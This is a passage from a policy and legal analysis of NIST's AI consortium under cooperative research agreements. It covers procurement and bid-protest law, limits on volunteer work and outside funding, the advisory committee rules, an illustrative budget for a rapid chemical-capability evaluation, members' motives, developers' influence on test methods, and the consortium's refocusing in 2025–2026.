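The appeals court sent the question of whether the agreements were procurement contracts back to the trial court. In a footnote, Roth also asked whether the sales arrangement broke the ban on funds, but did not answer. The ruling established that a competitor can sue and that calling an agreement a CRADA does not settle whether it is one. It gave laboratories little guidance on how much research an agreement must contain.

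The ruling could still matter for AI testing. The court was concerned with particular sections of the agreements, so one task could be an unlawful purchase even if the rest of the research plan was sound. If the centre paid a firm to run its chemistry tests one year and had the same firm run them for free under a CRADA the next, a rival evaluator would have an argument much like Chem Service's.

The question about funding could also come up without NIST paying anyone. If NIST gave a company a set of government-written test questions and let it charge developers to take the test, the company would be earning money from government property.

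### Complaints to GAO

Besides auditing agencies, GAO rules on bid protests, which are companies' complaints that an agency broke the rules when it awarded a contract. GAO's *Spire Corporation* (1994) concerned an ion implanter, a machine that hardens the surfaces of objects such as aircraft parts. Spire had controlled the Navy's machine since 1988 under a cooperative agreement. In August 1994, the Navy told Spire to prepare it for shipment because another company, Implant Sciences, would use it under a new agreement.

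Spire protested within days. The Navy explained in a letter of 29 August that the new agreement was a CRADA. Spire had 10 working days to challenge it under the CRADA statute but did not do so until 14 October. GAO dismissed the protest as late and never decided whether the Navy should have held a competition.

GAO wrote that, as a general matter, an agency may use a CRADA only if the purpose is to transfer technology from a federal laboratory to an outside party for joint research. An opponent of the AI consortium could argue that it doesn't meet this requirement, because much of the expertise there moves from members to NIST. That argument seems fairly weak, because the statutory definition sets no direction for the transfer and lets partners contribute nearly anything to the research. GAO also did not need to apply its comment to the facts in Spire's case.

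GAO's decisions on other agreements outside procurement law follow a similar pattern. In *Resource Development Program & Services, Inc* (1989), GAO refused to review a cooperative agreement without some initial showing that the agency should have used a procurement contract. In 1995 it considered and denied a protest from Energy Conversion Devices about a defence research agreement on solar cells. In 2006 Exploration Partners challenged NASA's funding agreements with SpaceX and another company. GAO dismissed the case but said it would hear a timely claim that an agency had used such an agreement where the law required a contract.

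GAO's decision on a protest over military health care is perhaps the most encouraging for NIST. The protesters claimed that the military had used resource-sharing agreements with civilian providers to avoid procurement law. GAO rejected the claim because the agreements were clearly within the authority Congress had granted. NIST could defend the consortium the same way if it could show that members were doing specified research.

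Timing makes a protest even harder. GAO hears complaints about the misuse of cooperative agreements only before the award, according to *GAO Affirms No Jurisdiction over Post Award Cooperative Agreement Challenges* (2020), a note by the law firm Wiley. A competitor could see the public notice for a consortium in time to object, but it might not hear about a one-to-one research agreement until NIST announced it, after both sides had signed.

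Courts may be growing more willing to review unusual agreements. In 2025 a judge of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims held that the court could hear protests over "other transactions", a flexible type of agreement that the Defense Department uses for research and prototypes. The judge based this partly on the billions of dollars that the government awards this way each year. That reason hardly applies when the government pays nothing, so the ruling may do little to help a company challenge a CRADA.

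### Help from volunteers

Congress also restricts the unpaid work agencies may accept. Under the U.S. Code's *Limitation on voluntary services* (2011), federal officials "may not accept voluntary services" except in emergencies that threaten life or property. Without this limit, volunteers might later demand wages, and Congress would have to fund work it had never approved.

The Treasury broke this rule between February 2010 and April 2011, when four people worked for it without pay for four to fourteen months. Three of them wrote daily briefings on European financial markets. The Treasury argued that all four had orally waived any claim to pay. GAO ruled in *Department of the Treasury* (2014) that an oral waiver was not enough. Before starting, a person offering free work must sign an agreement stating that they expect no payment and waiving any later claim to it.

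The law treats work on those terms as "gratuitous" rather than "voluntary". In an older decision, GAO described voluntary service as work people do on their own initiative "without a proper request from or agreement with the United States".

A CRADA solves this problem for the work it covers. The statute expressly allows a laboratory to accept staff and services from its partner, and the two sides agree in writing before they start. GAO confirmed in *General Services Administration* (2003) that free services under a formal agreement are not voluntary services. It cited a 1940 decision that let the Secretary of Commerce, whose department now includes NIST, accept free services under a written agreement. Members' employees also have little reason to claim wages from NIST, since their employers already pay them.

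A retired chemist who emails the centre and spends a weekend correcting its test questions has no such agreement. This may be one reason NIST requires members to name even people who help informally, though it has not said so.

Free help can still cause problems under a written agreement. GAO warned agencies to avoid conflicts of interest and to consider whether a task is "inherently governmental", meaning that only a federal employee may do it. For example, if an AI developer's engineer offered to score a rival's model for free, the offer might satisfy the rule on voluntary services, but few people would trust the score.

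### Money from outside

Congress would have much less control over agencies if they could raise their own money. An official who receives money for the government must therefore deposit it in the general fund of the Treasury unless another law makes an exception. An agency also needs specific authority to add to the budget Congress gave it, or "augment its appropriation". If a foundation sent the centre $1 million for computing, the centre would need a legal basis for keeping it.

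Under section 3710a, a laboratory that signs a CRADA may "accept, retain, and use funds" from its partner, and the partners Congress listed include foundations. A foundation could therefore sign an agreement with NIST and pay for computing as part of a specified research project. The same provision gives NIST a basis for charging consortium members a fee.

Free services are legally simpler to accept than money. In its 2003 decision, GAO considered a plan under which estate agents would find offices for federal agencies for free and landlords would pay the agents' commissions. The rule on augmentation did not apply because the government would receive no money. The same reasoning should cover a cloud company that gives the centre free computing time. GAO also noted that the agents' interest in high commissions could conflict with the government's interest in good value. An AI evaluator that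 works for the government for free may have a similar conflict if it gets most of its income from the companies it evaluates.

It would be riskier for a foundation to give NIST $300,000 to pass on to a university whose chemists were working on the same project, because the ban on funds has no exception for money that came from another partner. It would be safer for the foundation to pay the university directly. NIST could also use the donation to hire its own chemists for the joint work, if there was time to recruit them.

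### Advice from a group

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when outsiders advise an agency as a group. An agency that wants such a group must give it a charter, balance its membership, announce its meetings and normally open them to the public.

Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, an advisory committee can include any committee "or similar group" that an agency sets up or uses (reference chapter, *Federal Advisory Committee Act*). McDougal (1994), in a memorandum for the Federal Housing Finance Board also titled *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, warned that whether the Act applies depends heavily on the facts and is somewhat uncertain.

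Signing a CRADA does not settle whether the advisory committee rules cover the consortium. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What types of committees or groups are not covered* excludes committees that Congress has exempted by statute, but section 3710a, which authorizes CRADAs, does not mention advisory committees. NIST's best argument that the rules don't apply is that the consortium exists to do research. Its members contribute their own data and expertise, and NIST makes the decisions.

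This argument would be stronger if members had run more tests. Their documented work consists mostly of advice, and a court might ask how a task group that agrees on recommendations and sends them to NIST differs from an advisory committee. NIST can reduce the risk by asking each member for its own findings rather than a group position, because the Act mainly concerns collective advice. No public ruling appears to address whether the Act covers a CRADA consortium.

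If it did, NIST would have to apply the Act's openness rules to meetings where companies may discuss unreleased models. NIST could close some sessions to protect trade secrets, but it would have to justify doing so.

### What NIST can't insist on

A member can promise to finish a set of tasks by 1 March, and section 3710a does not prevent NIST and a partner from writing that date into a one-to-one research agreement. A court might enforce it. In *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Inc. v. The United States* (2008), the U.S. Court of Federal Claims treated a CRADA for a munitions conveyor as a government contract and held a trial over the agreement's protection of proprietary information.

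The standard consortium agreement requires only reasonable efforts and contains no firmer promise that NIST could enforce. NIST also warned applicants in 2023 that it could not guarantee it would use the products they offered.

The agreement doesn't entitle NIST to a fixed number of hours either. Spire's 1988 agreement with the Navy did require Spire to provide 1,750 hours of machine operation over five years, but Spire got control of an expensive machine in return. If the centre offered something equally valuable for a set number of chemists' hours, the exchange might start to look like procurement by barter.

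A consultancy that can bill clients $150 an hour for its chemists will usually finish a client's project before it helps NIST, and "reasonable efforts" probably doesn't require it to turn away business. Membership also doesn't give NIST exclusive use of anyone. The same chemists could spend the following week advising the developer whose model the centre is testing, unless some other contract forbids it.

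Without a warranty, NIST also can't demand that a member fix a faulty scoring guide for free. In a procurement contract, NIST could ask for a date, a number of hours, a dedicated team, limits on work for developers and the right to reject faulty work, but it would have to pay for all of them.

### Three weeks and 20 chemists

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks, and early tests suggest it is unusually good at planning chemical syntheses. The centre already has access to the model under a developer agreement. It now wants 20 chemists for 100 hours each to write tasks and grade the answers, enough computing time to repeat every task, and a signed report before the release.

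The figures in this example are illustrative. The chemists' 2,000 hours would cost $300,000 at $150 an hour. If they wrote 1,000 tasks and the centre ran each one 20 times at $2 a run, computing would cost $40,000. An outside expert who spent 80 hours on the report at $250 an hour would add $20,000. The total of $360,000 is 3.6% of the centre's reported yearly allocation of $10 million.

| Item | What a member may give | What NIST may supply | What NIST must buy |
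|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists ($300,000) | Existing questions, advice on methods, and any time its named chemists can spare for joint research | Its own chemists, with help from other agencies | Guaranteed hours on this model |
| Computing ($40,000) | Free computing time, or money for joint research | Its own computers | Guaranteed capacity on particular days |
| Signed report ($20,000) | Technical findings, without a warranty | The government's own assessment, signed by federal staff | An outside expert's report, with a deadline and a duty to correct mistakes |

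The chemists are the hardest to get for free. A hundred hours in three weeks is about 33 hours a week, so each employer would have to release a chemist from most of their normal work. Only chemists already named in a member's agreement could be sure of starting in time.

Suppose eight suitable chemists are already named, and their employers can spare each of them for 25 hours. The centre would get 200 hours, a tenth of what it wants. It would still have to buy the other 1,800 hours for $270,000.

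There are also limits on how those 200 hours could be used. The centre wants to know about one model, for its own use, by a fixed date, which is much closer to buying a service than to doing joint research. The 2023 consortium agreement also excludes national security results on particular models. The eight chemists could instead improve a general method for grading synthesis plans, which the centre's staff could then apply to the model. Under a one-to-one research agreement, the chemists might be able to work on the model's own answers, but the centre would still need a genuine research purpose.

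Computing is easier to donate. A cloud company could lawfully provide all $40,000 worth for joint research, and the developer may run the model on its own servers anyway. But some of the largest cloud companies also make AI models, and a developer might refuse to let a rival's computers store an unreleased model's answers on chemical weapons. If a donor needed its machines back in the second week, the centre would have no contract to enforce.

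The centre's own staff could write and sign the report, using whatever members had provided. If the centre wants an independent expert to vouch for the figures, it should pay for that. The expert could report, for example, that the model gave workable instructions in 40 of 100 cases. Government officials, not a member or a contractor, should judge whether this makes the model a threat to national security.

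### Combining a CRADA with a paid contract

People who favour CRADAs can fairly reply that an agency doesn't have to use one instrument for everything. Finkenstadt's *No Contract, No Budget, No Protests* describes a partnership that led to a tool for procurement protests without any exchange of money. The title's "no protests" is optimistic after Chem Service, but the example shows that unpaid collaboration can produce something an agency needs. The agency can use an ordinary contract for the rest, and the contractor clause in NIST's consortium agreement lets paid contractors work alongside members.

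In the three-week example, the centre would need to have prepared both parts in advance. Members could have spent the previous year developing and checking general chemistry tasks, and the centre could have signed a contract that let it order chemists' hours at short notice. If it had to start a competition for that contract after learning about the model, it could easily miss the release, even with $300,000 to spend.

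The Chem Service dispute, in which NSI had both a contract and a CRADA for the same repository, shows why the two should be kept separate. If a consortium member is also a NIST contractor, NIST should record which tasks are joint research and which are paid services. It should also avoid moving a task from the paid contract to the unpaid agreement just because money is short.

Joint research could still make the purchase smaller. If members' earlier work cut the chemists' time on the new model from 2,000 hours to 1,200, the centre would save $120,000. It would have to buy the remaining $180,000 of work under a procurement contract.

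## Who controls the work, and what do members get in return?

Consortium members pay their own staff to do work that NIST directs, and they give up patents and some freedom to publish. More than 280 organisations accepted those terms, so most presumably expected some return other than money.

### What members hoped to gain

The best public evidence of members' motives comes from the statements NIST collected when the consortium opened. Press offices probably wrote many of them, and few mention self-interest, so some motives have to be guessed.

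Many members wanted to influence NIST's guidance. Altana, which uses AI to map global supply chains, hoped to "help shape the guidelines, tools, methods, protocols, and best practices" behind industry standards. Amazon wanted to help inform international standards "in the interest of our customers". NIST's guidance is voluntary, but many organisations build on it. The chip company AMD had based its responsible AI strategy on NIST's AI framework, and California wanted to apply it to public services. If NIST changed its advice, both might have to rewrite their rules.

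Such organisations also gain from learning early what NIST is planning. The Cyber Risk Institute, whose members are banks and other financial institutions, maintains a cybersecurity assessment tool based on NIST's work. Six months' warning of a change to that work could save it from rushing an update. According to the consortium's application page, NIST gives members the complete list of the consortium's activities, with their goals and outcomes. NIST has published only fragments of this information.

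Membership also brings regular contact with officials. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, called itself a leading deployer of AI systems for the US government. Its engineers could learn a lot about what federal agencies want by working beside NIST staff for a year. The firm said only that it would bring its expertise to the government, but someone there had probably thought about future contracts. Benefits Data Trust, a non-profit, valued the consortium as a place where leaders, developers and users of AI could meet.

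Small companies probably gained the most from a public association with NIST. Backpack Healthcare pointed out that it was the only paediatric mental health company in the consortium, which it said "recognizes our innovative AI initiatives". NIST had chosen the company to take part in research and had not judged its products, a difference that a parent choosing a therapist for a child could easily miss.

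Evaluators had a further reason to join, because more organisations may want their services if NIST settles on good methods. Apollo Research, for example, hoped the work would help to form a "robust field of AI evaluations".

### Who can afford to work for free

These returns are uncertain and slow, but the costs begin at once. At the earlier illustrative rate of $4,000 a week, lending one specialist to one task group for a day a week costs an employer about $40,000 over a 50-week year. Doing the same for all six groups would cost about $240,000.

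Covering all six groups would take 0.12% of the engineers' time at a company with 1,000 engineers, but 24% of the researchers' time at a non-profit with five. The non-profit would more likely pick one group and miss the decisions in the other five.

Evaluators also have a growing alternative to unpaid work. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have been promoting independent firms that check their companies' safety practices, according to the Associated Press' November 2026 story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. An evaluator with two spare researchers might sell their time to a developer instead of lending it to NIST. But developers can limit what these firms see and can stop using them, so an evaluator that needs the next contract has a reason to be lenient.

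*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh published on 28 September 2026, proposes a way to pay evaluators without leaving them dependent on particular developers. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from AI companies that choose to take part, and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers would still pay for the audits, but they could no longer choose a lenient auditor, and auditors would not lose their next job for reporting a serious problem.

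The clearinghouse proposal says that safety claims about AI rely "entirely" on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. That is an exaggeration, because NIST's centre has done more than 40 evaluations, although few of the results are public. The proposal's funding argument is stronger. If ten developers each paid $2 million a year, the clearinghouse would have $20 million, twice the centre's reported allocation, and could pay for expert time that the consortium has to request as a favour.

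Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can stay out. A federal clearinghouse could also come under political pressure. The authors warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, which is partly why they want private auditors to do the testing and Congress to protect the government's role in overseeing those auditors.

The clearinghouse would not make the consortium redundant, because auditors would still need agreed methods. A standard that began in one of NIST's task groups could become part of the test for accreditation, and somebody would still have to pay for the time people spend writing it.

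### Do AI companies shape their own tests?

NIST's list of consortium members includes developers such as Amazon and Anthropic, as well as people who test models like theirs. The developers also help work out how such tests should be done.

A company could tilt a method in its favour without cheating. Suppose a task group is deciding how to score a model's instructions for making a toxic compound in ten steps, and a developer's chemist suggests counting an answer as dangerous only if all ten steps are right. The rule sounds reasonable, since one mistake can ruin a synthesis. But a model that got nine steps right would score zero, even though a trained chemist could correct the tenth. If private tests had shown the developer that its models usually made one mistake, only the developer would know that the rule would make them look harmless.

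The usual reply is that membership is open and NIST decides. An evaluator could object to the ten-step rule, and NIST's staff could reject it under clause 3.7. Rival developers might also object if the rule favoured only one of them. NIST also has good reason to include developers, because they know how their systems work and can identify proposed tests that would be impossible to run.

Each part of that reply has limits. Membership was closed to new applicants for more than two years, and small members can't attend everything. Developers compete, but they all benefit from cheap tests that rarely delay a release. NIST's final say protects the method only if its staff have the knowledge and time to spot a bad rule, and the centre has been losing staff.

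There is no public evidence that a company has skewed a consortium method, but so little of the work is public that outsiders would have trouble finding any.

Critics have better evidence about the choice of topics. NIST held a workshop in November 2023 to plan the consortium and proposed a working group on society and technology. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025), a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, recalled asking at the workshop for every group to consider problems such as bias and discrimination. Oduro wrote that NIST never took up the request and that the proposed group became the one on safety and security.

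Her account doesn't show that any company asked for this change, but some participants felt NIST had pushed their concerns aside while President Biden was still in office. After the new administration described the renamed testing centre as industry's main point of contact in government, Oduro expected things to get worse. NIST still invites universities and non-profits to join, but that doesn't guarantee that the consortium will study what they care about.

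### How NIST can change the work

Clause 6.1 of the 2023 agreement requires every member to accept the same amendments and lets NIST remove any that refuse. A university that dislikes a change can argue with NIST or leave, but it can't keep its old terms. Losing one of 280 members would hardly affect NIST. If dozens of the most skilled members refused together, NIST would have to listen, because it has no other unpaid workforce to replace them. There is no public sign that this has happened.

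NIST used this power soon after President Trump took office. He repealed Biden's executive order on AI, but the members' agreements stayed in force because they were contracts with NIST and did not depend on the order. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent members an updated agreement that dropped AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

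The text of that amendment does not appear to be public, so its effect on members' daily work is hard to judge. A researcher writing chemistry questions in February could probably have carried on in April. NIST apparently revised the contract before it revised its public description of the consortium, so outsiders had little way of noticing any change from that description. In June, Oduro could still quote NIST as saying that the group was "laying the foundation for AI safety across the world".

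In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan gave the consortium a new purpose, recommending that members work with NIST on a measurement science that would "promote the development of AI", FedScoop reported. The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework, according to Brookings, a policy research organisation. Members such as AMD, which had built their own policies on that framework, would have to decide whether to make the same changes.

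The consortium took its new name in May 2026. NIST said the consortium would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote the use of AI technology developed in the United States. In the formal notice, NIST called this the consortium's "refocused direction". The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) noted that the Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order and replace it with a different approach to AI.

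The wording changed again within five months. By 20 October 2026, NIST was inviting organisations to help promote the development of "super intelligence", and had added the phrase to most of the areas of expertise it listed. Applicants could offer skills in super intelligence governance or security vulnerabilities. The list no longer included safety, responsible AI, fairness or red-teaming, all of which NIST had asked for in 2023. NIST warned applicants that the consortium's activities could change with the government's priorities.

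That warning matters for long projects, because a university that hires a researcher for three years to work on a consortium task has no promise that the task will last even a year.

### The six task groups

NIST planned to restart the consortium's work with six groups and to broaden the subjects over time. The comparisons in the right-hand column are approximate.

| Task group | What it is meant to do | Closest working group of 2023 |
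|---|---|---|
| Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft | Prepare an early draft standard for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use | Capability evaluations |
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | Help build a toolkit for NIST's ARIA programme | Risk management for generative AI |
| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | Find the main gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation, and rank them | Capability evaluations |
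| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Work with IARPA on false information, leaks, faulty reasoning and attacks, so intelligence analysts can rely on language models | Red-teaming, in part |
| AI Documentation Cards | Write standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests | Risk management for generative AI, in part |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Share insights on new ways to measure and evaluate AI in these fields | Capability evaluations |

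The zero draft group has the clearest product, and it could have a lasting effect if a private standards body adopts its draft. For example, a hospital buying an AI system to read scans might ask the seller to show that the system was tested to that standard.

The evaluation methods group has a broader job. NIST wants its list of gaps to reflect many kinds of organisations and industries, so even a member that can't build a benchmark could contribute. A bank could point out that existing tests don't show whether a model gives the same advice to two customers with the same finances. The group would have to decide whether this was more urgent than, for example, the lack of a good test for long tasks by AI agents. That ranking could influence research for years, and a large company with staff to spare could push its own problems to the top.

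BENGAL fits awkwardly with the Action Plan because NIST named misinformation as one of the group's subjects less than a year after the White House told it to remove the word from the risk framework. The word probably means something different in each case. An intelligence analyst needs to know when a language model has made something up, while the political argument was mostly about whether the government should judge what people say online. A member that works on false statements by models can therefore still take part, though it may have to describe this as reliability work.

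Nothing in the new plan clearly replaces the 2023 group on synthetic content.

### What members may say in public

In 2024 NIST published dozens of enthusiastic statements from members. The amended agreement limits members to the approved statement mentioned earlier, which also includes a disclaimer that NIST endorses no products and directions to the two public notices. In July 2026 NIST added that "any further public statements should not be made" and that it would take "appropriate action" against members that went beyond the agreed text.

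Members may share news about the consortium on social media if it came from NIST. A member that wants to publish an opinion piece must first send NIST the draft. Consortium staff will then work with what is presumably NIST's public affairs office to review and clear it.

Some of the new text is sensible. Backpack Healthcare's claim that the consortium had recognised its work could have misled customers, and the new text would prevent such claims. A member might also reveal what another company had said in confidence.

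But NIST could have dealt with both problems by forbidding only claims of endorsement and the release of confidential information. Its wording also covers criticism. Suppose that, in the ten-step example, NIST accepted the developer's rule over the objections of two evaluators. The evaluators would know better than any outsider why the rule was wrong, but they would need NIST's permission to publish an article about the dispute. The restriction therefore weakens the best defence against industry influence, which is that evaluators sit in the same groups and can object.

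The scope of the review is unclear. The agreement restricts what members say about the consortium, so a university professor can presumably still write about AI policy without asking NIST. But NIST's answer about opinion pieces refers to any "external piece" and doesn't limit the subject, so a cautious university lawyer might tell the professor to submit the article anyway. NIST has not said how long clearance takes, and a slow review could delay an article about a bill in Congress until after the vote.

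The rule also reduces one of the main benefits of joining, the use of NIST's name. A start-up can still use the name, but only in a sentence that hundreds of others can use and that makes clear to customers that NIST has not tested its product. Influence and early information are as valuable as before, but members with enough staff to attend meetings get more of both.

### Dependence on an unsettled agency

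Unpaid members can't finish the work by themselves, because NIST's staff have to organise the groups, settle disagreements, combine the results and publish them. Members whose task group relies on the testing centre have had particular reason to worry in 2026.

The White House removed the centre's new director in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director, the Associated Press reported. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

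People disagree about how being closer to the president would affect the centre. Some critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Siegel Singh, who had co-written the clearinghouse proposal six weeks earlier, said she hoped the government would rely on nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others think the change could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more of both, which is welcome but also shows that the companies being tested care who tests them.

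The consortium depends only partly on the centre. In its March 2026 presentation, NIST listed the centre and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as separate AI programmes. If the laboratory's staff lead the standards and documentation groups, those groups could continue with little disruption. The chemical and biological group looks more vulnerable because the centre has the specialised team in that field.

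Members also need NIST to publish. If the AI agreement makes members wait for the joint report, as the food agreement does, officials who withheld a report would also be withholding work that members had paid for. But the June 2026 order to stop publishing covered only assessments of particular models, so a report on methods would be more likely to come out than one with embarrassing scores.

A more gradual danger is that sensitive testing moves elsewhere. Hindustan Times reported that a White House memo on national security in June discussed threats from AI and mentioned security officials but not the centre. Analysts told the newspaper that findings were unlikely to reach other researchers if security agencies took more control. A university chemist could still help NIST design a test, but might never hear whether it worked on a new model, and so could not improve it.

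In comments to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, questioned what government testing is for if the government encourages AI companies to run their own evaluations or hire outside firms. Consortium members could reasonably ask the same question before lending their best people to NIST.

### A loss of safety, or a return to measurement?

The consortium has arguably lost its purpose since 2025. NIST founded it to support safe and trustworthy AI, but has since dropped safety from the consortium's name and from the expertise it seeks. The testing centre has moved in the same direction. In March 2026, the first two focus areas it listed were spreading AI through the US economy and encouraging other countries to adopt American AI. An agency with those aims may not be eager to publish a test that makes an American model look dangerous. In 2025,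 Oduro complained that the government was abandoning years of research on well-documented harms.

The other view is that NIST has gone back to measurement, which it does best and has done since 1901. Members understood in 2024 that the consortium was about measurement too. BABL AI's chief executive welcomed its work on "a measurement science", and the software trade group BSA looked forward to "interoperable techniques and metrics". When the AI Safety Institute lost "safety" from its name, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as "more or less the same", including voluntary agreements with companies and evaluations of risky capabilities. More than 40 evaluations and the revival of the chemical and biological group support that judgement.

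The second view is more accurate about the technical work. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is equally useful to officials who want to promote AI and those who want to restrain it. Most of the six groups could have existed under Biden with the same members and nearly the same tasks.

It is less convincing about the choice of what to measure. Adobe joined in 2024 hoping to work on authenticating digital content. It is still listed as a member, but none of the six groups is responsible for that work.
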